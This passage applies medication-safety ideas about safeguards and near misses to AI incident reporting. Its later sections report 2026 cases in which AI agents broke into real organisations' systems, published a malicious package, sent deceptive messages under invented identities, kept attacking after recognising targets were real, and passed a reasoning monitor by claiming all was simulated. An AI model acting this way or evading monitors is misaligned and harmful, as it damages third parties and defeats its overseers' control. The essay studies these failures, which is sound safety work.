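Leapfrog tries to make cheating difficult. It generates a slightly different test for each hospital from a larger pool of questions. The time limits leave little time to reconfigure the software between seeing the orders and entering them. A hospital has to wait 120 days before it can try again. Some of the orders are harmless and shouldn't set off a warning, so a hospital can't get full marks by switching on every alert or by claiming to have seen warnings that never appeared. Classen and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of hospitals a year are disqualified for too many false alarms or for running out of time.

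These rules make it hard to memorise the answers, but a hospital can still concentrate on the eight published categories and neglect dangers outside them. The hospital also records its own answers, so Leapfrog relies on it to report honestly on the dangerous orders. Hospitals that take the test repeatedly do better than first-timers. They may have fixed the gaps the test revealed, which is what Leapfrog wants, or they may have become better at taking the test.

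An outside measure would help to settle this. In a 2013 study that both Classen and Co cite, hospitals had 43% fewer preventable injuries from drugs for every 5 points higher they scored. If the relation were causal and held across the whole range, the rise in the average score from 54% to 66% should have reduced such injuries by nearly three-quarters, which seems too large. A more likely explanation is that hospitals that configure their software carefully are careful in other ways too. Leah Binder, who heads Leapfrog, told Becker's Hospital Review that "hopefully" the systems also catch errors that could harm real patients.

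### Alerts that nobody obeys

A warning stops an error only if the prescriber acts on it. In the Leapfrog test, a message that a doctor can dismiss with one click counts as much as a block that prevents the order. The software in Hamburg would have received full credit for the colchicine overdose, although the doctor ignored its alert.

The share of dangerous orders that the software stops is the share that trigger an alert multiplied by the share of those alerts that doctors heed. Suppose a hospital's system flags 66% of dangerous orders and doctors heed 50% of the alerts, so that it stops 33%. The hospital then switches on every alert, and the system flags 94%. If the extra alerts tire doctors so much that they heed only 30%, the system stops 28%, fewer than before despite its higher test score. (The 50% and 30% are invented.) This loss of attention, known as alert fatigue, is the main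 reason hospitals turn alerts off. Co and colleagues want hospitals to turn more of them on, but accept that the alerts will first have to become more specific.

Who sees the warning may also matter. *Physician Order Entry Or Nurse Order Entry?* compared doctors and nurses entering orders for newborn babies in the same system in Iran. The rate of errors intercepted by the warnings was 4.5% when doctors entered the orders and 8.1% when nurses did. Perhaps the nurses took the warnings more seriously, but they may also have had more wrong orders that triggered warnings.

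### A language model at an online pharmacy

In *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*, Pais, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested a newer kind of safeguard at Amazon Pharmacy. When a prescription arrives, a technician retypes the doctor's directions in plain language, such as "take one tablet by mouth once daily". A pharmacist then checks the result and sends it back if it is wrong. Pais and colleagues, some of whom work for Amazon, use "near miss" narrowly, to mean an error that somebody corrects before it reaches the patient.

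Their tool, MEDIC, helps the technician. A small language model picks out the parts of the doctor's directions, such as the dose and frequency, and fixed rules assemble them into a standard sentence. The tool offers no suggestion if the parts contradict the pharmacy's drug database or an essential part is missing. It also compares what the technician types with the original directions and flags differences.

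Pais and colleagues first had people review suggestions for 1,200 past prescriptions. A general-purpose language model produced 4.38 times as many errors as MEDIC, and a model trained on 1.5 million directions produced 1.51 times as many. But in the roughly 80% of cases where MEDIC made a suggestion, the second model made only 0.58 times as many errors as MEDIC. MEDIC made fewer errors overall because it offered no suggestions for the difficult prescriptions. In practice, a technician would have to type those, and the comparison doesn't count any mistakes the technician might make. The general-purpose models also date from 2023, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

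The flagging function caught 95.1% of a set of past errors. Pharmacists had already caught all of these errors, so the test can't show whether the tool would flag the ones they miss, which matters more for an additional barrier. The tool performed differently in live use, and Pais and colleagues attribute the difference to unpredictable human behaviour, limits of the system and poor data.

In live use, near misses involving directions fell by 33% (95% confidence interval 26% to 40%) compared with the pharmacy's earlier software. Pais and colleagues present this as a gain in safety, though the same fall might look like a loss in a good-catch programme. Near misses can fall because technicians make fewer errors or because the pharmacist catches fewer of them. The following figures are invented.

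| What changed | Wrong directions sent to the pharmacist | Near misses | Wrong directions that reach patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool (pharmacist catches 90%) | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| The tool prevents a third of errors | 667 | 600 | 67 |
| The tool prevents a fifth, and the pharmacist catches 75% | 800 | 600 | 200 |
| The tool prevents none, and the pharmacist catches 60% | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |

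Near misses fall by 33% in each of the last three rows, but patients are safer in only one. The last row is far-fetched, but the row above it is less far-fetched because a fluent sentence in standard form may look right to a busy pharmacist even when the dose is wrong.

The first explanation is still the most likely, since the tool's suggestions did well in the human review and technicians adopted them 28.5% more often. Technicians also edited the adopted suggestions 44.3% less, which could mean that the suggestions were better or that technicians had begun to trust the tool too much. Pais and colleagues acknowledge the limits of a before-and-after study and the lack of direct feedback from patients. The pharmacy could find out more by having a second pharmacist recheck a random sample of approved directions, with and without the tool, and counting the errors the first pharmacist missed.

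### AI as a second checker

Other researchers have used language models as a barrier by having them review prescriptions. In *Performance of large language models in prescription review* (2026), Huang, Sun and Liu gave five models 100 prescriptions from the question bank of a Chinese competition for pharmacists, with 270 known items to assess. The worry about known tests applies to this seeded-error test too, since the models' training data may include old competition questions. The prescriptions also contain far more to find than ordinary ones do. On a real ward, where most orders are correct, users would soon stop paying attention to a checker that raised many false alarms, however well it did on the competition questions.

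A model's score on its own matters less than what it adds to a human check. Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) studied this across 16 clinical specialties in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*. According to the summary in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, they found that a model and a physician together detected significantly more medication errors than either did alone.

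This is good news, but it doesn't rule out over-reliance. Suppose the model and the physician each catch 60% of errors when working alone. Together, they would catch 84% if their checks were independent. If they catch only 70%, the pair still does better than either one alone, but the physician is catching only a quarter of the errors the model missed. As with the pharmacist and the nurse, those errors may be harder to catch, or the second checker may trust the first too much. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could give physicians the same missed errors with and without the model's approval attached.

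A trial may also understate the problem. Physicians who know they are in a study of errors have a reason to stay alert, whereas a pharmacist who has seen a model get a thousand prescriptions right may read the next one less closely. To measure this, researchers would need to run a seeded-error test during ordinary work, using a few wrong prescriptions that the model has approved, with someone ready to stop them before they reach a patient.

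One test would not be enough either. Co and colleagues expect AI checkers to vary even more between hospitals than ordinary alerts do, because each hospital has different data and a model's performance can drift as the data change. They recommend testing AI tools for ordering drugs at least once a year, in the hospital that uses them, with a method like Leapfrog's.

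## What AI incident definitions and databases record about harmless failures

Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out computer tasks by itself, is clearing old files from a company's servers and mistakenly issues a command to delete the customer database. A permission check might block the command, or the command might run but the database turn out to be an obsolete copy that nobody needed. The medication index would put the comparable drug errors in categories B and C, respectively. The main definitions of an AI incident differ on whether either outcome counts, and none distinguishes between the two.

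### The OECD's incidents and hazards

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) bases its definitions of AI incidents and hazards on a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws. According to *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), an AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. Harm includes injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident".

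Perset and Aranda class near misses as hazards, so both versions of the database case are hazards. They also class AI-related risks that could lead to incidents as hazards, such as a dangerous design feature that has not yet caused a failure. Their term "hazard" therefore covers the Council's Categories A to D. A count of hazards is even less informative about safeguards than a count of harmless medication errors, which leaves out Category A.

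The OECD also defines harm more broadly than the Council does, counting a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights as harm in itself. If a chatbot shows one customer's medical record to another, who closes the window without reading it, that could be an incident even if nobody suffered.

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 criteria for reports of incidents and hazards, seven of them mandatory. According to the law firm Burges Salmon's *OECD publishes paper on AI incident reporting*, people from the organisation that developed or deployed the system can also describe actions they took to "cease, prevent or mitigate risks". The company in the example could mention its permission check there, or equally how it retrained the agent afterwards. If the database survived only by luck, the company would have no action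 to enter, and an analyst could not distinguish its report from one whose author had skipped the question.

### Laws that mostly require harm

The EU's AI Act uses the narrower term "serious incident". As Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, quote it, the definition covers an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of four results:

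- death or serious harm to a person's health
- "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Neither version of the database case would qualify. The company has two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, ten to report a death and fifteen to report other qualifying incidents. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) see the clause on fundamental rights as a partial exception to the harm requirement, presumably because a company can breach an obligation without measurably harming anyone.

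The EU AI Act's duty to report incidents leaves a large gap for AI agents. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues note in *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) that a successful attack on an agent does not trigger the duty unless it causes harm. If attackers take over a company's agent and the company shuts it down before they do any damage, the company does not have to report it under the Act. The reporting duty applies from 2 August 2026, although the EU has postponed the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

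California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of the law's definition of such an incident requires harm. For example, theft of a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury", as Sidhu and colleagues quote the clause. Gomez and colleagues' version adds property damage. Loss of control over a model also counts only if it causes death or injury, and a further clause covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.

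The exception is a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer "to subvert the controls or monitoring" in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". The developer must report this even if it causes no harm, and the wording doesn't seem to require that the deception succeed. For example, a backup monitor might immediately catch one model trying to disable its monitoring, while another model succeeds, runs unmonitored for a week and happens to do nothing dangerous. If both cases show enough added risk, the developer must report both under the same clause, even though its safeguards worked only in the first.

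The clause excludes deception in evaluations designed to elicit it. This keeps ordinary test results out of the incident reports, but it also omits the cases where a developer is most likely to know how many attempts its monitors missed.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now uses California's definition. An earlier version set a much higher threshold, tied to the death or serious injury of 100 people or a billion dollars in damage. Gomez and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no binding AI framework required near-miss reporting. That is true of near misses in general, but as they acknowledge, California's deception clause does not require confirmed harm.

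### "Near harm" and "issue" in the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, defines incidents more broadly. Its short definition is "an alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated". Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) explain in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that near harm means behaviour that would have caused harm "if not for other environmental factors". Their example is Uber's self-driving cars running red lights.

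"Environmental factors" suggests chance, such as an empty crossing. But an event would presumably also count as a near harm if a pedestrian was on the crossing and an alert test driver braked in time. "Near harm" would then have the same weakness as the broad sense of "near miss" in hospitals, because it would cover both the driver who braked in time and a driver who was looking at a phone while the car went through an empty crossing.

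McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, proposed a second tier, called "issues", for reports that did not qualify as incidents. They defined an issue as an alleged harm "that has yet to occur or be detected". A backlog of such reports had built up, including at least nine about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians, where the editors knew of no misidentification. The idea came partly from computer security, where specialists list software flaws separately from any break-ins that exploit them.

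The label "issue" covers two situations that are very different for judging a safeguard. If the harm has yet to occur, the issue is close to a Category A event. If the harm has occurred but nobody has detected it, the safeguards have already failed.

Paeth and colleagues plan to align their definition of "issues" with the OECD's definition of "hazards". To do so, they will have to address near misses, such as a self-driving car running a red light without hitting anyone, which the OECD counts as hazards but the AI Incident Database counts as incidents.

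| Definition | Must harm have occurred? | Does it separate a failure stopped by a safeguard from one that was harmless by chance? | Is there a field for what stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD incident | Yes | No; neither counts without harm | Only an optional account of actions taken by the developer or deployer |
| OECD hazard | No | No | The same optional account |
| EU serious incident | Yes, with a partial exception for fundamental rights | No; neither normally counts | Sidhu and colleagues describe none in the EU's draft form |
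| California and New York critical safety incident | Yes, except for deception | No | None in the definition |
| AI Incident Database, incident | No; near harm is enough | No | None in the definition |
| AI Incident Database, issue | No | No | None in the definition |

### How cases get into the databases

Even with such a field, the public databases would contain few intercepted failures. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor finds its cases in news reports, and McGregor and colleagues wrote in 2022 that most of their database's reports came from the popular press. Bystanders can see a car run a red light, but when a permission check blocks a command inside a company, the only record may be a log file, and journalists are unlikely to hear about it. The reporting probability for intercepted failures is therefore likely to be very low, whereas it is high in hospitals whose pharmacists log every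 call to a doctor.

The AI Incident Database also encourages reports with a leaderboard of top submitters, which can inflate its counts just as a good-catch programme can.

Someone would also have to fill in a field for what stopped a failure. The database hosts optional classification schemes, including one for types of harm and another for the goals, methods and technical failures of AI systems. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, it held more than 750 incidents, of which 214 were classified under the harm scheme and 188 under the failure scheme. News reports often leave out technical details that editors need to classify incidents. The companies that run the systems are much better placed to say what stopped a failure.

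These companies often have several barriers. Sidhu and colleagues describe filters that screen what users type and what the model produces, slower classifiers that re-examine flagged conversations, and monitors that periodically review logs. If a filter blocks a dangerous answer, it never reaches the user, but if a monitor finds the answer in the logs a week later, the user has already received it. A report that says only that the company's monitoring "detected" the answer could refer to either case.

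### What recent proposals would add

Sidhu and colleagues include their own reporting form. It has an optional space for "known limitations, safeguards, or mitigations relevant to the incident", but no question about which safeguard, if any, stopped the failure. Reporters enter when somebody detected the incident, but not how. The form also fits harmless failures badly, because reporters have to select at least one type of harm, and the choices run from physical harm to reputational harm and "other", with no option for none. The company whose agent tried to delete the database would have to select "other" and explain that no harm occurred.

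Pustozerova and colleagues asked 23 experts what a report about a compromised AI agent should contain. Their list includes messages, data read and written, the agent's permissions, and every tool it used, with the tool's response. It doesn't include what stopped the attack. An investigator could often work this out from the records, since a refused command might appear among the tool responses. But they would have to read each case in detail, and a log wouldn't necessarily show why an attack that nothing blocked did no harm.

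Gomez and colleagues developed eight criteria for deciding which incidents need international attention. One, the near-miss criterion, is whether "a closely averted incident" has revealed a type of failure that could affect other systems or countries. They applied the criteria to ten cases, including a database of access credentials that security researchers found exposed online. The exposure had caused fairly little harm but could have caused a great deal, and it met the near-miss criterion. In an appendix, they link this criterion to whether controls were adequate. That is close to distinguishing incidents that were caught from those that were harmless by luck, but the criterion as they summarise it doesn't include who or what averted the incident.

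Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that a company write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier system. This is a structured argument that the system poses no unacceptable threat. An incident would be "any event which weakens a claim" in that argument, whether or not it caused harm. The company would have 24 hours to report the event, its effects, and the company's response.

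This definition can separate intercepted failures from harmless ones that got through, though Ortega does not present it that way. Suppose a company claims that its filter blocks instructions for attacking a power grid. If the filter blocks such an answer, the claim stands and the company has nothing to report. An answer that gets through weakens the claim, so the company must report it even if the user loses interest. But the separation depends on what the company claimed. If the company had claimed that the model would never produce such an answer, the blocked answer would also be an incident.

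Under this scheme, a regulator might receive many reports of errors the filter missed and few of errors it caught, so the regulator could learn how the filter fails but not how often. Ortega also notes that companies could reduce their reporting duties by making fewer claims, and suggests that a government agency review each case before release.

### Should harmless failures count?

Gomez and colleagues argue for including events without confirmed harm mainly because developers often see the dangerous event but not its consequences. If a model helps someone design a weapon, the developer has a record of the conversation, but any attack would happen elsewhere and perhaps months later. A rule that requires confirmed harm may produce no report until it is too late to act. Gomez and colleagues would require immediate escalation for a short list of events, such as help with a chemical or biological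 weapon. They base this on the WHO rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox.

Other dangerous industries already report failures that hurt nobody. Ortega mentions a US nuclear plant whose secondary containment, a structure that helps keep radiation in after a meltdown, was out of action for eight hours in 2024. The operator had to notify the regulator even though there was no sign of a coming meltdown. Sidhu and colleagues cite some advocates of broad AI reporting who argue that failures too small to matter individually can cause serious harm together.

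The case for narrow definitions is mostly practical. Reports take time to write, and officials may have to read each one. A company with a two-day deadline also has little time to decide whether an event "could plausibly lead to" harm. Ortega imagines a response team that learns its system will be used to amplify an attack on a water treatment plant, but has no expert on water or cybersecurity on call. The team may be unable to judge whether the attack could plausibly do serious damage. It is usually easier to establish whether somebody has died, though it may not be easier to establish whether the AI system caused the death.

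Incident reports can also expose trade secrets and personal data. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker might provoke an incident to force confidential information into a report, and that companies worried about exposure may report less.

Governments can use different definitions for different purposes. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, discuss both mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels, and treat the right design as depending on circumstances. McGregor and colleagues suggest that a second tier could waive penalties so that companies disclose an event before settling its classification. European aviation rules already combine mandatory and voluntary reports, remove identifying details and protect the people who report.

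A field for what stopped the failure would be useful under any of these arrangements and would add little work. The question Oregon asks its pharmacies has only a handful of fixed answers. Fixed answers would also suit Pustozerova and colleagues, who prefer broad categories because they reveal less than free text.

Individual reports would make no sense for failures that automatic filters stop constantly, but companies could report totals. In their guidelines, Sidhu and colleagues ask companies to record how many alerts were false and how many failures their monitors missed. A company could calculate an interception rate from the number of missed failures and the number of correct alerts, but, like a hospital, it can count a missed failure only if something else finds it.

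## Sorting the AI incidents of 2026 by what prevented harm

In the summer of 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents they were running had acted on real people and computers without permission. A hospital reviewing a wrong dose would ask whether the error reached anyone and what kept it from doing harm, and the disclosures are detailed enough for us to ask the same about these incidents.

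### The hospital test, adapted

An AI system's action has reached somebody if it took effect on a person or system outside the operator's control. The operator is whoever runs the AI. If an agent deletes a file on the tester's own machine, the error has not reached anyone, but if it deletes a file at another company, it has. Each action then gets three entries:

- whether it reached anyone
- what stopped it (a planned check, a chance catch or nothing)
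- why no harm followed, if it reached someone harmlessly (repair, chance or unknown)

The entry for what stopped the action is based on a question Oregon asks pharmacies. The last entry distinguishes harm prevented by intervention from harm avoided by luck, a distinction the Council's categories C and D make only partly. Breaking into a system counts here as reaching it, and harm means a further loss, such as stolen customer data or deleted records. Some legal definitions might count the break-in itself as harm.

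The scheme is only an illustration. No regulator or company uses it, and other people could reasonably fill in some of the entries differently.

### Malicious code that an outside project refused

AISI tests what the most capable AI models can do. In July 2026, it ran a hacking challenge on simulated networks 122 times, using seven models. The *Incident Report* explains that AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full abilities. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5, a model in Anthropic's Claude family, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

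In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented identities to push for its approval. A member of the public became suspicious of the code and opened it in an isolated environment. According to the security news site SC Media, he also used Claude to help evaluate the code and concluded that it was malicious. A developer on the project then closed the request to add it.

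The developer refused the code, so it never became part of the project. That refusal was a planned check, because reviewing proposed changes is part of running such a project. The member of the public presumably had no duty to review the code, so his was a chance catch.

The same agent also sent deceptive messages and files to real people. These are harder to classify, like wrong pills that a patient was handed but didn't swallow. A deceptive message can start to mislead someone as soon as they read it, so it makes more sense to count the messages as having reached people, even though nobody is known to have fallen for them.

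AISI noticed the problem on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, when a planned check, its general security monitoring, flagged unusual data transfers. It ended all the runs within an hour. AISI had no dedicated monitor watching the evaluation as it ran, and says one could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. It also says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

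### Four incidents in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude models could have reached the internet. Across six of them, models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they had access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests. In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, that the review had missed.

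Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python programmers install software. PyPI's own security systems removed it after about an hour. This planned check worked, but only after the package had run on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get into the company's database, so at least one company was harmed. The July disclosure does not cover what happened on the other 14 systems, and the package may have reached some or all of them without causing harm. A single letter for the whole incident would hide most of this.

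In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the exercise's fictional target, and obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four, the model eventually recognised that the company was real but carried on, and no check stopped it.

An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then concluded that the target was real and ended its attack. In July, Anthropic cited this among its reasons for "cautious optimism". Its researchers later re-ran the model from points within the same transcript, and it kept attacking in most of the re-runs. They now think the stop "may have been a lucky outcome".

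The re-runs change how to classify the case. The stop first looked like a safeguard that had worked late, because safety training is supposed to make a model stop in such situations. It now looks more like chance. Hospitals can't get this kind of evidence, because a pharmacist shown the same order a hundred times would remember it. The share of re-runs in which the model stops is in effect the rate at which its own restraint intercepts the error, and here it was below half.

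In the earliest case, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it could not abort its task. Anthropic has not yet studied this incident as closely as the others. If the model tried to stop and had no way to, a safeguard that might have worked was missing. It remains unclear what ended the attack.

### Hugging Face and the Australian government sites

In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that were meant to stay isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of the agents took part in the attack. They were apparently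 trying to find out how the software that scored their test worked. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* that they had also accessed four other public services.

The best-documented Australian case concerns a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into the Medicare portal, where it retrieved non-public data, read parts of internal files and created a small test file.

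OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, 54 days later, after a review of billions of past runs. It wrote to the responsible agency 29 days after that, on 10 September. The agency's staff found the email a day and a half later and confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September.

This incident makes two entries because the agent's two attempts ended differently. The institute's system stopped the first, but nothing stopped the second, which a search of old records eventually found.

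Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents accessed at least four Australian government sites, including the Medicare portal. Another case involved a research database at the New South Wales crime statistics office. An OpenAI executive told a parliamentary committee in October that the company now watches its models in real time during tests, which had allowed it to notify the state within 48 hours. He also admitted that the company's first responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

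The new alarm is a planned check, and it seems to have greatly shortened the time to discovery. But the agent had already got into the database, so the case still counts as reached rather than intercepted, and it is unclear whether the alarm ended the intrusion sooner. Australia's government has since said it will require companies to report immediately when a model acts out of control. Infobae notes that the official statement doesn't define what counts as out of control, so it is unclear whether companies would have to report an attempt that a safeguard stopped.

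### The cases side by side

The table lists actions instead of incidents, because one incident can contain several outcomes.

| Action | Reached anyone? | What stopped it | Harm, or why there was none |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's test: malicious code offered to a project | No | A chance catch, then the project's planned review | Did not arise |
| AISI's test: deceptive messages to real people | Yes | Nothing before they arrived | No harm found; reason unknown |
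| Anthropic: package on PyPI | Yes, 15 systems | Nothing in time; PyPI removed it after about an hour | Harm at one company; unknown on 14 systems |
| Anthropic: company with the same name as the target | Yes | Nothing | Harm |
| Anthropic: research model's break-in | Yes | Nothing in time; the model then stopped | No further loss reported; probably chance |
| Anthropic: early Opus 4.6 | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
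| OpenAI: Hugging Face and four other services | Yes | Nothing in time | Unknown |
| OpenAI: attempt at the health institute | No | The institute's planned check | Did not arise |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | Yes | Nothing | No loss of personal data found; reason unknown |
| OpenAI: New South Wales database | Yes | Nothing in time; a live alarm sped up discovery | Unknown |

Outsiders stopped both actions that did not reach anyone. The table includes no case in which an operator's own safeguard stopped an action in time, but such catches seldom become public. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries have systems for collecting near misses, while AI has no widely adopted one. The table therefore can't be used to estimate an interception rate.

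### Whose barrier is an outsider's refusal?

The software project's records would count the developer's refusal of the malicious code as a planned recovery. For AISI, the refusal was closer to chance, because AISI had not arranged the review and the agent could have chosen a project whose developers approve changes after a glance. AISI's safeguards should get no credit for the refusal, just as a hospital's safeguards get none when a patient notices he has been given his roommate's pills and refuses them.

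Software projects review code and PyPI scans packages because strangers send them bad code. These defences reduce the expected harm, and operators may reasonably rely on them. But an operator that counts them as its own will overrate its safeguards, and outsiders still have to do the checking. The record should name the barrier's owner as well as its type. The project can then count a catch as planned while AISI counts the same catch as external.

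People report more incidents than a company's description of its automated monitors might suggest. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Presumably some of those people were staff with a duty to check and others were users who happened to notice. A record of how each incident was discovered would need to separate the two groups.

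### Is "no harm" a finding, or has nobody found it yet?

Monitoring a Category D patient overnight can settle whether there was harm, but the AI cases have no comparable check. AISI writes that its investigation has not identified any real-world harm, and Simon Willison, who writes a software blog, quotes its technical report as qualifying this with "the best of our knowledge". OpenAI told the Australian agency by email that its review "found no evidence" of access to patient-level records. Both statements are careful, and weaker than a statement that no harm occurred.

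Early accounts have also proved incomplete. In the case of the company with the wrong name, Anthropic's July disclosure mentioned credentials and rows of data, and its later assessment added that the model had deleted records. The four other services in the Hugging Face case came to light after OpenAI's first disclosure. A search for harm would therefore have found less in July than in September.

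How an incident is sorted depends heavily on who investigates it. An operator can read what its agent did, but usually can't see what happened afterwards on someone else's server. The server's owner can, if it knows to look and still has the records. In the Medicare case, the agency's staff began their checks almost three months after the break-in. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that the EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs may run out before anyone recognises a slow compromise. Anthropic's January incident came to light in August, so logs kept for only six months would already have been gone.

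An entry of "no harm" should state who looked for harm and when. "None found by the operator as of 10 September" is a useful entry, and the result of a later search by the affected organisation can replace it.

The public record often doesn't support even that much. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a ledger, compiled by Manifold Security, of 59 incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators had not intended. Manifold found a median of 70 days between the first action and disclosure, and only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause. Manifold sells AI security, so it has an interest in the problem looking serious, but the cases here fit the pattern. Without the root cause, a reader usually can't tell whether there was a safeguard or which one failed.

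### Where the hospital analogy holds

As in the insulin case, the same failure led to different outcomes in Anthropic's four incidents. In each, the isolation that should have kept the models off the internet was missing. One company lost records, while another is not known to have lost anything except temporary control of an application. The outcomes differed because of the target and what the model did next, so they can't be used to judge the isolation.

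An event that reached someone without harming them would therefore have exposed the fault as well as a harmful one. Anthropic acted on this principle when it stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, a day before it identified the three incidents. If somebody had noticed the January break-in at the time, whatever harm it did, Anthropic could have closed the connection before the other incidents, which began in April.

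Reached events can also reveal that a hospital or laboratory has misjudged which safeguard failed. In July, Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' training. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* blamed both operational security and two problems in the models' behaviour: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. If Anthropic had filed the cases as successes because little harm was known, it would have had no reason to re-examine them.

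### No single patient to examine

When a nurse gives a wrong dose, it is clear which patient to examine. It can be harder to tell who was affected by an AI incident, because a package on a public registry can run on strangers' machines, and an agent that scans 9,000 targets leaves thousands of owners with systems to check. The people affected may not notice on their own. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact in July had not detected the break-ins.

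AI operators have a transcript of nearly everything the agent did. Hospitals have no comparable record and could not review every dose they have given. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

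However, finding four known incidents doesn't show how many unknown ones the search would miss. The test of Amazon's tool for prescription directions had the same weakness, because it used errors that pharmacists had already caught. METR's investigation of Anthropic's incidents could help, because its agreement gives it access to transcripts from outside the period when the incidents occurred. If METR searches a sample without starting from Anthropic's list, the overlap between the two searches would give a rough estimate of what both missed, as the overlap between case notes and incident reports did in hospitals.

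### One fault in many copies

Hospital errors mostly happen one at a time, but an AI fault can recur wherever the same model runs under the same conditions. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* describes a coding assistant that sent a file of company passwords to an external AI service in 10 separate sessions over three weeks. The account comes from NordLayer, a security vendor. This could count as one incident or ten, and Sidhu and colleagues list the question among the field's open problems.

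AISI counted 19 actions in 10 runs and says that they clustered into a few connected behaviours, so the total depends heavily on whether one counts actions, behaviours or runs. Such actions occurred in 9 of 43 runs for Mythos 5 (21%) and 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). But the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. A confidence interval that treats the 43 runs as independent trials would therefore be too narrow.

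A milder form of this problem occurs in hospitals, in cases like the faulty potassium screen in Boston. An operator can record the number of distinct faults, which shows how much there is to repair, and separately record how often each fault occurred, which shows how many chances there were for harm.

Repetition also has an advantage, because one copy's lapse is good evidence about every other copy in the same situation, whereas one pharmacist's lapse is weak evidence about her colleagues. Anthropic simulated the main features of the package incident in a hacking exercise that could not be solved within the permitted limits. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, while two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.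 Still, Anthropic measured these rates within weeks of a single real incident. An operator can also halt every copy at once, as AISI did within an hour.

Some conditions are hard to reproduce. Pustozerova and colleagues note that agents combine tools, data and other agents as they work, so the conditions behind an incident may never have existed during testing. They leave open how to tell whether an incident generalises.

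### When the checker relies on the model it checks

Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. The misuse filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three incidents, and those in its coding product would have blocked two. A newer monitor that reviews the models' written reasoning after the fact would have missed the package incident, because it treated the model's claim that everything was simulated as true.

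The monitor read the model's explanation along with its actions, and the explanation was wrong. This resembles the primed double-check in Sydney, where one nurse told the other what to expect. If the monitor is a version of the same model, the two may also share blind spots, as two pharmacists can.

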